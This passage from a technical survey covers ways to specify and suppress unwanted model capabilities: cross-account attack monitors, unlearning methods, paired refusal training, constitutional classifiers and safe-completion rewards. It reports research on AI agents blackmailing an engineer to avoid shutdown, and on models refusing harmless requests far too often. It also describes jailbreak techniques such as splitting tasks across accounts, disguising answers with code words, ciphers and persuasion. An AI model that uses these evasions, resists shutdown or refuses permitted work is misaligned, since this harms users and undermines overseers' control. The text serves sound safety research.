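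Brown and colleagues built a monitor that does this as requests arrive. It gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. Once a group contains several moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads them together and decides whether to block the latest one. The monitor is fast enough for live use because it compares each request with a summary of every group instead of with all earlier requests.

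In tests with simulated traffic, a standard monitor caught nearly every attack that stayed within one conversation, but only about 20% of those spread across accounts. The new monitor caught the spread-out attacks about 30% earlier and added almost no delay to 99% of requests. Its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. It also caught some ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused similar prompts on different accounts.

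Grouping requests by similarity can miss parts of the same task that look unrelated. In a harmless example from Liao and colleagues, someone working on a robotics project asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. They trained a small embedding model to place questions from the same task close together, even when the subjects differ. When a new question arrives, their system retrieves the closest earlier ones from all sessions, and a guard model judges the whole set.

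The researchers tested this on 2,005 reworded questions, 55% of them from harmful tasks. The table shows how often each guard flagged questions from harmful tasks and from harmless ones.

| Guard | Detected with one related question | Detected with five | False alarms with five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.5% | 76.5% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.1% | 74.1% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.8% | 72.0% | 14.4% |
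| Qwen3-14B | 38.8% | 58.5% | 3.5% |

More context helped every guard, but the largest guard was the least likely to label anything harmful. For each question, the system could search all the other parts of the same task. In real use, the first few questions would arrive before there was anything to connect them to, so these detection rates apply best to the last part of a task.

Even the lowest false-alarm rate would be a problem if harmful tasks were rare. If one question in 10,000 belonged to a harmful task, a million questions would include 100 harmful ones. Qwen3-14B would detect about 58 of them and wrongly flag about 35,000 other questions, so about one alarm in 600 would be correct. The true ratio could be better or worse, because the harmless test questions also came from divided tasks and may not resemble ordinary traffic. Liao and colleagues describe their system as a way to select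 cases for review, and warn that an innocent user's unrelated questions could look harmful when combined.

The researchers also tested the retrieval step among 50,000 real user messages. The closest match came from the same task 95.7% of the time. This fell to 77.2% when they added five similar questions from other tasks for each test question. Similar questions were a bigger obstacle than the volume of traffic. Harmful tasks were especially hard to separate from similar tasks. In the hardest test, the five retrieval models found a correct first match for 51% to 62% of harmful questions, compared with 88% to 96% of harmless ones.

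### Harmless groups that look the same

Some groups of honest users may ask exactly the questions needed for a task that someone else has split into parts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) proves a limit on query monitoring in such cases. The paper is about people who copy a model by collecting its answers through many accounts, but the argument applies more widely.

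Suppose that thirty students each ask a chatbot about a different aspect of the Challenger disaster for a class project. Let $\pi$ be the chance that such a group appears in a given week, and suppose that its questions are statistically identical to those of a coordinated group with a forbidden purpose. A detector that catches the coordinated group with probability $\beta$ must flag the students just as often. Its false-alarm rate $\alpha$ is therefore at least $\pi\beta$, which gives

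$$\beta\le\frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

If a class like this appears every other week and the provider accepts a false alarm in 1% of weeks, the detector can catch at most 2% of the coordinated groups. Using a more powerful model on the same questions wouldn't raise that limit.

If the two kinds of group differ slightly, the provider can collect evidence over time. The best test needs about $\ln(1/\alpha)/D$ weeks, where $D$ measures how much the weekly evidence differs with and without a coordinated group. For $\alpha=0.01$ and $D=0.1$, that is about 46 weeks. This may be soon enough to catch people slowly copying a model, but a task made of six requests would be finished long before then.

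These limits apply to detectors that use only the requests. A provider may also know who is asking. Glukhov and colleagues recommended in 2023 that developers treat this as a computer security problem and use access controls that give trusted users extra permissions. Such controls work only within one company's systems. If a user asks one provider when Challenger last flew and another when Resnik died, neither provider has both requests to compare.

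## Choosing examples that mark the boundary of the target

Several of the earlier failures came from training examples that left the boundary of the target unclear. For instance, a model trained with RMU learned to react to the capitalized word "Challenger". A developer can keep using examples but choose ones that rule out such shortcuts, as CRCE did for image models by listing related concepts that the model should keep. Better examples still can't stop a user who splits a request between two companies.

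### The retain set as a boundary

Peleg and colleagues argue that the retain set "defines the effective forget set". Each harmless question in the retain set excludes some of the wrong rules that would otherwise fit the forget set. SUITE has four categories of these questions.

| Category | Example | Wrong rule it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Related subject | In what year did Challenger first fly? | Forget everything about the shuttle |
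| Same sentence form | How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100 meters? | Forget answers given in seconds |
| Same word, different sense | How deep is Challenger Deep? | React to the word "Challenger" |
| General knowledge | In what year was Julius Caesar assassinated? | Stop answering questions |

The related subjects have 16 levels of distance from the Challenger disaster. Level 0 is the shuttle itself, level 1 is the Columbia disaster, level 8 is the Hindenburg and level 15 is the International Space Station. Training uses half of the questions from levels 0 to 10, and the test uses the other half plus all questions from levels 11 to 15. Gemini 3 Pro proposed the levels and the researchers checked them, but the order is debatable. For example, Chernobyl ranks closer to the Challenger disaster than Apollo 13 does.

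The clearest evidence for the argument is that changing one algorithm's training data made the damage next to the target much smaller and hardly changed the forgetting. When the researchers trained a model with their own method, JensUn++, on direct questions and loosely related retain questions, it kept only one of the 25 disaster facts but also lost every fact about the shuttle itself. When they used SUITE instead, the model kept none of the disaster facts and still answered 36% of the questions about the shuttle, compared with 44% before unlearning.

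### What the fuller training set improved

The table compares the same two kinds of training for five other methods on Llama-3.2-3B. Each cell lists the figure for training on direct questions only, followed by the figure for SUITE. PDU treats unlearning as an optimization problem with constraints.

| Method | Revealed by direct or indirect questions | Revealed by reverse questions | Revealed by any question | Accuracy on facts to keep |
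|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 12% → 4% | 8% → 0% | 16% → 4% | 24% → 45% |
| JensUn | 0% → 0% | 12% → 0% | 12% → 0% | 46% → 49% |
| NPO | 28% → 12% | 92% → 0% | 96% → 12% | 41% → 40% |
| PDU | 24% → 20% | 92% → 24% | 92% → 36% | 40% → 47% |
| RMU | 80% → 68% | 100% → 96% | 100% → 100% | 47% → 50% |

Most of NPO's fall from 96% to 12% comes from reverse questions, which SUITE adds to the training data, so the fall overstates the gain in generalization. Indirect questions are a better test because neither training set contains any. Direct and indirect questions together recovered seven facts from NPO before the change and three after it. For PDU the number went from six to five, and for RMU from 20 to 17. With 25 facts and one training run each, such small differences could be due to chance.

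Unlearning can fail on a kind of question even when the training data includes that kind. When the researchers unlearned all four SUITE topics together with NPO, reverse questions could still extract 12% of the Challenger facts and 92% of the facts about the Salem witch trials. The researchers had tuned each method's settings only on the Challenger topic, which may partly explain the difference.

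The arrangement of the examples matters too. SUITE pairs each retain question with a forget question in the same format, such as the question about Usain Bolt with the one about the seconds after liftoff. The model then can't lower both losses just by reacting to the format. Without the pairing, the share of facts revealed by at least one question rose from 4% to 40% for GradDiff, from 12% to 28% for NPO and from 36% to 72% for PDU.

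### JensUn++

JensUn++ modifies JensUn, a method by Singh and colleagues that repeats the reply "No idea" until it is as long as the original answer. Models trained this way often write strings such as "NoNoNo". For JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues instead asked each untreated model about things it couldn't know, such as the currency of an invented country, and used its natural reply. For Llama, this was "I am unable to verify this information." They put "Unfortunately," in front, which made the forgetting more durable.

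The second change is prefix mixing. Half of the time, the training answer is just the refusal. Otherwise, the model gets the first few tokens of the true answer and learns to switch to the refusal. For an answer of three tokens, the chances of getting one, two or three tokens are about 27%, 14% and 9%. Without this step, the model still revealed 48% of the facts, even though it fitted the training examples almost perfectly, with a loss below one millionth.

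The third change balances the two parts of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_f\,\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_f+\lambda_r\,\mathcal{L}_r,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_f\|+10^{-5}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_f$ and $\mathcal{L}_r$ are the forget and retain losses, $g_f$ and $g_r$ are their gradients on the model's output scores, and the $\lambda$s are fixed weights. If the forget gradient has size 0.5 and the retain gradient 0.01, then $\alpha$ is about 0.02, which brings the two to the same size. The program skips this scaling while either loss is close to zero, and the retain loss starts out close to zero. Without balancing, the method needed a learning rate about 13 times as high to forget the facts.

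The fourth part of the method is pairing questions. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B after it unlearned the four topics one after another, 100 facts in total.

| Method | Facts revealed | Including adversarial questions | Gibberish answers | Accuracy on facts to keep | Accuracy on the closest facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 95% | 96% | 0.4% | 53.2% | 44.0% |
| GradDiff | 38% | 40% | 84.1% | 47.4% | 17.3% |
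| NPO | 29% | 29% | 25.3% | 43.3% | 24.0% |
| PDU | 33% | 35% | 79.6% | 51.8% | 30.7% |
| JensUn | 14% | 16% | 77.2% | 50.0% | 25.3% |
| JensUn++ | 3% | 3% | 0.0% | 51.6% | 38.7% |

JensUn++ also left 3% of the facts in Ministral-3-3B and Qwen3.5-9B. JensUn left similar shares (4% and 2%), but most of its answers to questions about the target were gibberish. Fluent answers can be worse than gibberish if they are false, as when the NPO model invented a scandal in response to a question about Britney Spears. JensUn++ made Qwen's answers to ordinary requests worse. A judge comparing answers gave the unlearned model a score of 36, where 50 means equal quality.

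The adversarial questions came in ten forms absent from the training, including French and Spanish translations, scrambled words, digits in place of letters, and role-play. They added at most two percentage points for any method in this experiment. This is encouraging, but the test is fairly weak. All ten forms are variants of direct questions, and they drew fewer facts from the untreated model (64%) than plain direct questions did (71%). French and Spanish also use the same script as English, so they don't test the change of script that defeated unlearning in Hindi.

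PDU revealed none of the facts under direct questions, but 20% of them once indirect questions were included. The three facts that JensUn++ still revealed all came out through indirect questions, the only one of SUITE's three main question types not used in training. Its success on the other 97 facts suggests that forgetting can carry over to new descriptions, though SUITE's indirect questions were all written from the same set of instructions.

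To test relearning, the researchers took models that had unlearned all four topics at once and trained them further on the retain questions, which don't contain the target facts. With JensUn++, the share of facts revealed rose from 8% to 11% in Llama, from 10% to 12% in Qwen and from zero to 23% in Ministral. With JensUn, the share ended at 18%, 20% and 45%, respectively. Someone who trained the models on text about the disaster would presumably recover more.

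### Damage next to the target

Unlearning still damages the facts closest to the target. When JensUn++ unlearned the topics one after another, accuracy on these facts fell by 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Ministral's accuracy fell by 16 points, from 29 correct answers out of 75 to 17, when all the topics were unlearned at once. One unlearned Llama model no longer answered a question about who went to India with Steve Jobs in 1974, although the target was only his illness. Peleg and colleagues call for more research on this problem.

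It is also unclear how much each category of retain question contributes. Without the questions that have the same sentence form, JensUn++'s accuracy on the facts it was meant to keep fell from 50.5% to 48.5%, a difference of 13 questions out of 650. Without the questions that use "Challenger" in another sense, it fell to 49.5%, and accuracy on that category rose from 62% to 68%. The researchers suggest that the questions about the shuttle already show the model harmless uses of the word.

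### Choosing languages that cover others

Multilingual forget sets have a similar coverage problem. Unlearning in every language requires translating every request, and in tests by Skow and colleagues it also produced more gibberish. Their method, COVER, selects a few languages so that unlearning in those should also protect the rest.

COVER needs harmless questions in all the languages, but no translations of the forget set. It compares the model's activations for a question in language $s$ with those for questions in language $t$. The margin is the similarity to the question's own translation, minus the similarity to the closest different question. If a Spanish question has a similarity of 0.80 to its Russian translation and 0.65 to the nearest other Russian question, the margin is 0.15. Averaging over questions gives $M_{s\to t}$, and a set of languages $S$ gets the score

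$$F(S)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\max_{s\in S}M_{s\to t}$$

where $T$ contains the languages left out. Each of these counts only through its best match in $S$. The full method combines this score with related measures, such as how well $S$ covers the worst-served language, and learns their weights from 180 earlier unlearning results.

In the main test, each model had learned facts about invented authors in six languages. The researchers made it unlearn some of these facts in three of the languages, then measured how much access remained in the other three. COVER's choice reduced remaining access by 7.8% to 27.3% compared with the average over all 20 possible choices of three languages. The largest reduction was from 39% to 29%, for Tiny Aya, and the smallest was from 49% to 45%, for Llama. For that Llama request, reusing the three languages that worked best for an earlier request would have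 lowered remaining access to 37%.

COVER had a small effect on written answers. Across all six languages, 25% to 26% of answers still revealed the facts in full after COVER, compared with 27% to 29% for three other choices of languages. The gain also shrank on real news articles translated by people. Remaining access fell by 6.1% for Aya and 2.6% for Qwen when prompts came from the beginning of an article, and by 2.0% and 0.9% when they came from the middle.

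COVER therefore carries over somewhat to languages absent from the forget set. But the models had learned the facts in those languages too. The tests don't show whether three well-chosen languages would protect a fact in the many other languages a commercial chatbot can use.

### Pairs on both sides of a refusal boundary

Examples can mark a boundary in refusal training in the same way. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, wanted a model to refuse requests for political manipulation but answer factual questions about the same election. Training Qwen3-8B only on refusals of harmful political requests made it refuse far too much. In one version, refusals of such requests rose from 9% to 85%, but refusals of the safe prompts in XSTest also rose, from 2% to 74%.

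To show the model where to stop, the researchers used a program to rewrite each harmful training request as two requests on the same subject, one still harmful and the other harmless. They added about 5,000 of the harmless ones to the training data, with answers from the original model, and tested the effect on 1,539 new pairs.

| | Without the harmless counterparts | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the harmless request | 32.9% | 4.2% |
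| Refused the harmful request | 91.9% | 87.7% |

The difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from 0.59 to 0.84. The model refused 64 harmless requests, down from 507, but failed to refuse 189 harmful ones, up from 125. That is probably a good tradeoff for a civics tutor, but it might not be for a target where a single answer could do great harm.

The test pairs resemble the training pairs because the same program wrote both. For the test, the program started from an older batch of prompts, but the researchers did not complete a full check for near-duplicates. The same guard model checked the training refusals and scored the test. The result shows that the model learned a finer boundary for this style of request, but not how it would treat questions that voters write themselves, or indirect and compositional requests. The experiments cover one topic and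 mainly one model.

López-Ávila and colleagues also examined how hard examples disappear from automatically written training data. When they prompted the model once to refuse each harmful request, it produced no acceptable refusal for 19.9% of the requests. Many pipelines would drop these requests, which may be the ones the model most needs to be trained on. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced the share to 0.2%. The paper doesn't establish that keeping these examples makes the final model better.

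The answers paired with harmless examples also matter. When the target model's own answers replaced those from another data set, refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, but the rate of unsafe answers on broader tests rose modestly.

### Forget sets written from a field's name

All of these methods still need examples of the target. Zhu and colleagues had a language model generate forget sets from a field's name, so the model's output determined what counted as part of the field.

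GPT-4o-mini first divides the field into ten subfields. For each, it writes 20 key points at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD, and then five short chapters on each of the 800 points. These steps are meant to make the text more varied. Just asking the model to list key facts about the field was much less reliable. With RMU on Llama3-8B, for example, the lists didn't lower accuracy on the biosecurity test. On cybersecurity, though, the lists sometimes worked slightly better.

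The generated chapters also did better than excerpts from the novels at removing knowledge of Harry Potter while preserving general ability. This may be because a textbook chapter states facts about the story directly, whereas an excerpt shows only a scene. If so, the original documents are not always the best examples of the knowledge they contain.

In the biosecurity and cybersecurity tests, the retain set was general encyclopedia text, which does little to mark the boundary between hazardous and ordinary biology. With one unlearning method on Mistral-7B, the generated biosecurity set cut accuracy in college biology from 73% to 40%. The experts' set cut it to 46%, so the problem isn't specific to generated text. Harmless biology questions in the retain set might have prevented some of this damage, as questions about the shuttle did in SUITE.

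These tests are also multiple-choice, while the forget sets are running text, so the format does change. But the tests don't show whether a model would still reveal the knowledge in a written answer, or to someone who described a subject without naming it.

### Listing only what to keep

*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) instead lists only what the model should keep. Anything outside the list is part of the target, so the developer doesn't have to anticipate every harmful subject or every way of asking about it.

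Listing what a model should know is practical only for specialized models. Nobody can list everything a general assistant should know, but a museum could list what its visitor guide needs. The boundary problem can still arise, though, because facts on the list can together reveal one that was left out. If the guide has to know the dates of shuttle flights and the biographies of astronauts, a visitor can combine them to work out that Judith Resnik died on Challenger.

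## Training on written rules, reasons and the harm of outputs

A developer can also describe the target behavior in written rules. A museum that wants its visitor guide to avoid the Challenger disaster could write "Do not give details of the accident" and "Do explain how the shuttle worked". Such rules cover questions that nobody has listed, if the model or classifier interprets them correctly. But developers often turn the rules into examples before training.

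### From rules to examples

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built guard models for Anthropic from a "constitution", a written list of restricted and permitted kinds of content. Their published constitution covers chemical weapons. Its restricted categories include obtaining controlled chemicals, and its permitted categories include explaining high-school chemistry and making a sandwich.

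The guard models train on texts generated from this list, together with a pool of ordinary harmless texts. A language model that will help with anything writes requests for each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removes accidental refusals. Programs then paraphrase and translate the texts and apply known jailbreak techniques to some of them. The museum's first rule would become thousands of questions and answers about the accident, some in French and some written as role-play.

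The written rule therefore contributes mainly to the choice of examples. Someone can read the list, notice a missing category and generate data for it the same day, which is hard to do with a set of labelled texts. The list also names permitted categories as well as forbidden ones. When Sharma and colleagues added examples from the permitted categories to the general pool of harmless text, robustness against attacks improved by more than 40%. Harmless examples help the classifier catch attacks because a developer has to set its threshold so that false alarms stay rare. If the classifier confuses school chemistry with weapons, the threshold has to be lenient, and more attacks get through.

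The trained classifiers, built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, also blocked more attacks and refused fewer ordinary requests than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did when it judged texts using written instructions. But the basic instructions described the task only briefly and didn't include the full list of rules, so this doesn't show that examples work better than the rules they came from.

Another comparison suggests that earlier safety training can interfere with a written rule. Classifiers performed best when their training started from a model with no safety training. The researchers think safety training has already taught a model what counts as harmful, for example that all talk of explosives is dangerous, and that this conflicts with a narrower rule.

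### Two systems behind the headline results

Anthropic tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field. It offered up to $15,000 per report. About 183 people actively took part and together spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports described a strategy that got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, though nine described one that did so for more than six questions.

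The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a real product. A later version, with a longer list of permitted content, refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the model without classifiers. In automated tests, it blocked 95% of the kinds of attack it hadn't been trained on, while the model without classifiers blocked 14%. But the red-teamers who spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype never tested this version, so their results don't show how well it would resist them.

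A false-alarm rate averaged over all traffic also hides which users are wrongly flagged most often. The later version wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam, but 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level test. Larger classifiers did better on such questions, which suggests that the smaller ones lacked the chemistry knowledge to apply the rule.

Measuring success was difficult too. The most successful participants often reworded forbidden questions to look harmless, or got very long answers that happened to match many points on the scoring list. Sharma and colleagues regard this as a weakness in the scoring, because such answers would help an attacker much less than their scores imply. That is plausible, but a capability specification would have to settle how much an answer helps.

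### Judging the request and the answer together

One of the original classifiers read only requests and the other only answers. Suppose a user asks the museum's guide to call seconds "apples". The answer "73 apples" reveals the length of Challenger's last flight but looks harmless to a classifier that reads only answers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could disguise answers this way, or scatter a request through a longer text for the model to reassemble. To address this, they use an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request.

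Disguises make the model less accurate. One of the attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a science test from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. The difference is worrying because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

The table compares four designs. A "serious failure" is an attack that got at least half the usual detail on more than five of eight forbidden questions.

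| Design | Serious failures | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The last design guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 in tests. Its first stage is a probe, a very simple classifier that reads Sonnet's activations and so adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system then combines the scores from both stages.

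The probe scores an answer while the model is still writing it, but each training label describes a whole exchange. An answer might begin with two harmless paragraphs about the shuttle and only then mention the 73 seconds. To avoid teaching the probe that the opening is forbidden, the researchers weight each position $t$ by its score $\bar z_t$, averaged over the last 16 tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_t w_t\,\ell(y,\bar z_t),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

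Here $y$ is the label, $\ell$ is the ordinary loss for a yes-or-no classifier, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favor high scores. With $\tau=1$ and scores of −3, −2 and 4 at three positions, the last position gets more than 99% of the weight. If the exchange is forbidden, the probe is barely penalized for scoring the opening as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the false alarm at the last position accounts for nearly all of the loss.

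The new design clearly uses less compute, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the failure rate of the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four serious failures, so finding only one could be luck. The prizes and test questions also changed between rounds. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the design with the probe in an estimated 1,736 hours, but experts outside the prize program did find universal jailbreaks for the version with a small and a larger classifier, using automated tools and considerable effort.

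Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% of the 2025 paper. But their table shows that the older design refuses only 0.073% when they rebuild and recalibrate it, so the new design explains little of the improvement. The 0.05% rate also applies to a narrow set of weapons topics in December 2025. A classifier with a broader target refuses more, as Anthropic found with the first biology classifier for Claude Fable 5.

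### How many categories a rule needs

*HaloGuard 1.0*, a July 2026 report from Astroware AI, illustrates how much detail a broad set of rules can require. The company wrote 46 rule files, 29 for harmful content and 17 for harmless content. These divide into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories, whereas earlier open guard models used roughly 9 to 14 categories.

Each subcategory contains instructions for the data generator. The one for arson lists words that harmful and legitimate requests share, such as "accelerant", and names the legitimate uses most likely to cause false alarms, such as fire investigation. For every harmful subcategory, the company also wrote a harmless counterpart on the same topic with much the same vocabulary. If a counterpart is missing, the program that assembles the rules reports an error. Nearly two thirds of the 1.26 million training records are harmless, and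 most of those lie close to a boundary. The counterparts use the same idea as López-Ávila and colleagues' political pairs, but across the whole rule set.

The smaller of the two resulting models, with 0.8 billion parameters, missed 9.5% of harmful requests and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones across seven tests. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of harmful requests caught with the share of flagged requests that were actually harmful, was 90.9. The best of the other open guards, with 7 billion parameters, scored 87.0.

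The comparison doesn't show that a guard needs 2,940 subcategories, because the models differ in training data and design as well as in rules. HaloGuard's largest leads were on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, and some of the wording in its examples came from those tests' companion training data. A rule set of this size is also a long list, and its writers had to think of every subcategory. The guard reads only requests, so it can't detect when a harmless-looking question has a harmful answer.

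### Training a model to reason about a request

Developers can also include rules in the text that the main model learns to write. OpenAI does this for its o1 and o3 models with a method called deliberative alignment, which Yuan and colleagues summarize. A program adds the relevant written policy to a request, and a reasoning model works through the policy before it answers. Another model, also given the policy, discards examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains on the reasoning and the answer but leaves the policy out of the request, so the model has to learn to recall the policy. Unlike the guard models above, a model trained this way learns from explicit applications of the rules, not just from labels.

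Wang and colleagues used similar steps, but their guidelines describe how to think rather than what to forbid. The model should work in several steps, reflect on them, give each a safety score from 0 to 1, and refuse if a score is low. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against Llama 3.1 models of two sizes after this training and after ordinary refusal training on the same harmful requests.

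| Type of request | 8B, refusals | 8B, guidelines | 70B, refusals | 70B, guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Jailbreak template | 45.5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
| Cipher | 58% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Past tense | 50% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
| Persuasion | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |
| Automatically revised | 96% | 68% | 94% | 58% |

Apart from the direct requests, these kinds of prompt were absent from the training data. Reasoning helped with every one of them, though persuasion still worked about 40% of the time. Reasoning also made the models better at using a new instruction. Many of the automatically revised attacks relied on invented roles or scenarios. When the researchers added a reminder about these at test time, the success rate fell from 68% to 14% for the smaller model and from 58% to 4% for the larger one. The same reminder did not help the smaller refusal-trained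 model and lowered the larger one's rate only to 84%. However, the researchers wrote the reminder after seeing which attacks had worked.

A model can reason correctly and still answer badly. In one example, a version trained without the final guideline gave its own draft a safety score of 0.0 and then produced the harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, training the model to base its answer on the score cut the success rate of jailbreak templates from 11% to 4.5%. OpenAI's o1-preview failed in a similar way on requests phrased in the past tense.

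The benefit was smaller for a model that already had safety training. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the guidelines cut the success rate of past-tense requests from 21% to 6%, but cut the success rate of persuasion only from 32% to 26%. Two methods that train the model's activations directly, with no written reasoning, lowered both rates to between 2% and 4%. Reasoning can therefore help a model generalize beyond the training requests, but other methods can work better. The study tested usefulness on coding, mathematics and tool use, which are poor measures of over-refusal.

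### Reasons, advice and stories

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic reported a sharper contrast between demonstrating good behavior and explaining it. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of text and measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional dilemmas. In each dilemma, the model worked as an agent and could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down.

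| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with reasons given in the answers | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

In all the training examples of similar dilemmas, an assistant resisted the temptation. Two thirds of the misbehavior remained after training on about 10,000 examples that gave little explanation. To get examples with reasons, the researchers told the model that wrote the answers to care about honesty, rules and human judgment, and then removed this instruction before training. The assistant acted the same way in both sets of examples, so the explanations probably account for most of the difference in results.

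The advice data differs much more from the test, because the user has the dilemma and the model only talks about it. In a final step, Claude rewrote each answer after comparing it with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave and why (and is separate from the classifiers' lists). Without the rewrite, misbehavior was 19%, so the quality of the advice mattered far more than the format.

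In separate audits covering many other situations, training on dilemmas similar to the test did not reduce misbehavior, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on cases like the test can therefore make the test less useful as a warning without removing the misbehavior it was meant to detect.

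Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Together, the documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers don't know which features of the stories matter, but they suggest that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

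Even here, some of what the models learned seems tied to the name Claude. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when a scenario gave the AI a different name. Models trained on the constitution still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. This is a milder version of the problem with the unlearned model that reacted to the capitalized word "Challenger".

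These experiments show that some training data generalizes much better than other data, but they used older, mostly mid-sized models and measured success with Anthropic's own tests. A blackmail rate of 19% also means the problem is far from solved.

### Scoring the answer

Explanations still don't settle how training should treat a request whose purpose is unclear. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, two users ask for the same technical details about setting off fireworks. OpenAI's o3 answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the more suspicious-sounding one. Refusing the second request achieved nothing if the details are harmless, and if they are dangerous, o3 still gave them to the first user.

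Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores what the answer contains. It keeps the policy-based reasoning of deliberative alignment but changes the reward for reinforcement learning to

$$r = h\cdot s$$

where $h$ is the answer's helpfulness and $s$ its safety, both from 0 to 1. An answer with a serious violation gets $s=0$ and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A minor violation lowers the reward without removing it. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a safer alternative. With invented scores, the museum's guide might earn the following when a visitor asks how long Challenger's last flight lasted.

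| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "73 seconds" | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| A polite refusal and an offer to explain how the shuttle worked | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The scores needn't change if the visitor asks about "the disaster of January 1986" instead, because the answer would reveal the same fact. Of the training methods covered so far, this one comes closest to a capability specification. OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to match. The old version was based on whether a user was seeking instructions, and the new one is based on whether the answer would make harm materially easier. For example, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work but not a usable procedure. Apparent intent still matters somewhat, since the model should refuse a user who openly states a harmful purpose.

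Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior.

| Comparison | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Matched model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
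| Matched model, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

In the matched pair, the model with safe-completion training was much more helpful than its counterpart and slightly safer. Automatic graders found the safety gain mainly where a request's purpose was unclear, as the theory predicts. On openly malicious requests about illicit behavior, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe, though its unsafe answers tended to be less severe.

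On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the matched models were about equally safe, and the one with safe-completion training was more helpful. Graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers to these prompts as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. The new reward and GPT-5's greater ability to understand the policy may each explain part of this difference.

### Harm that no single answer contains

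The reward depends on one request and one final answer, so it doesn't account for what a user learns by combining several answers. In the earlier example of Judith Resnik, the museum's guide would earn a high reward for giving each of the two dates, although a user could infer from them together that she died on Challenger.

Safe-completion training could make such combinations easier, because a general overview gives the user something to combine with other answers, while a bare refusal gives them almost nothing. Liao and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's partial refusals often contained useful information of this kind. They did not test a matched model with ordinary refusal training, so their finding doesn't show that the new reward caused the problem.

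A developer could score a whole conversation, or everything an agent does during a task, and lower the reward when the combined result is harmful. The judge would need to recognize the harm in a long record of ordinary steps, and the training data would need enough examples of tasks that people had divided up. Even so, each score would cover only one record, and a visitor who used another account to ask for the second date would start a new record.

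## Removing the capability and testing for its absence

If the museum's guide had never learned how long Challenger's last flight lasted, no rewording and no second account could get the number from its memory. Some researchers therefore try to remove a capability so thoroughly that further training doesn't quickly bring it back. Others keep the relevant text out of the training data from the start. Both groups still use examples to define the target, but they test for the capability more directly than most of the studies described so far.

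### Examples as illustrations of a capability

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, treat the forget set as a sample that illustrates an unwanted capability. The examples need not come from the model's training data. As in concept removal, the standard of success is a reference model that never trained on the target, which they call an oracle. But they score the unlearned model by training it on the forget set at several learning rates and recording the best performance that any attempt recovers, rather than by asking it questions.

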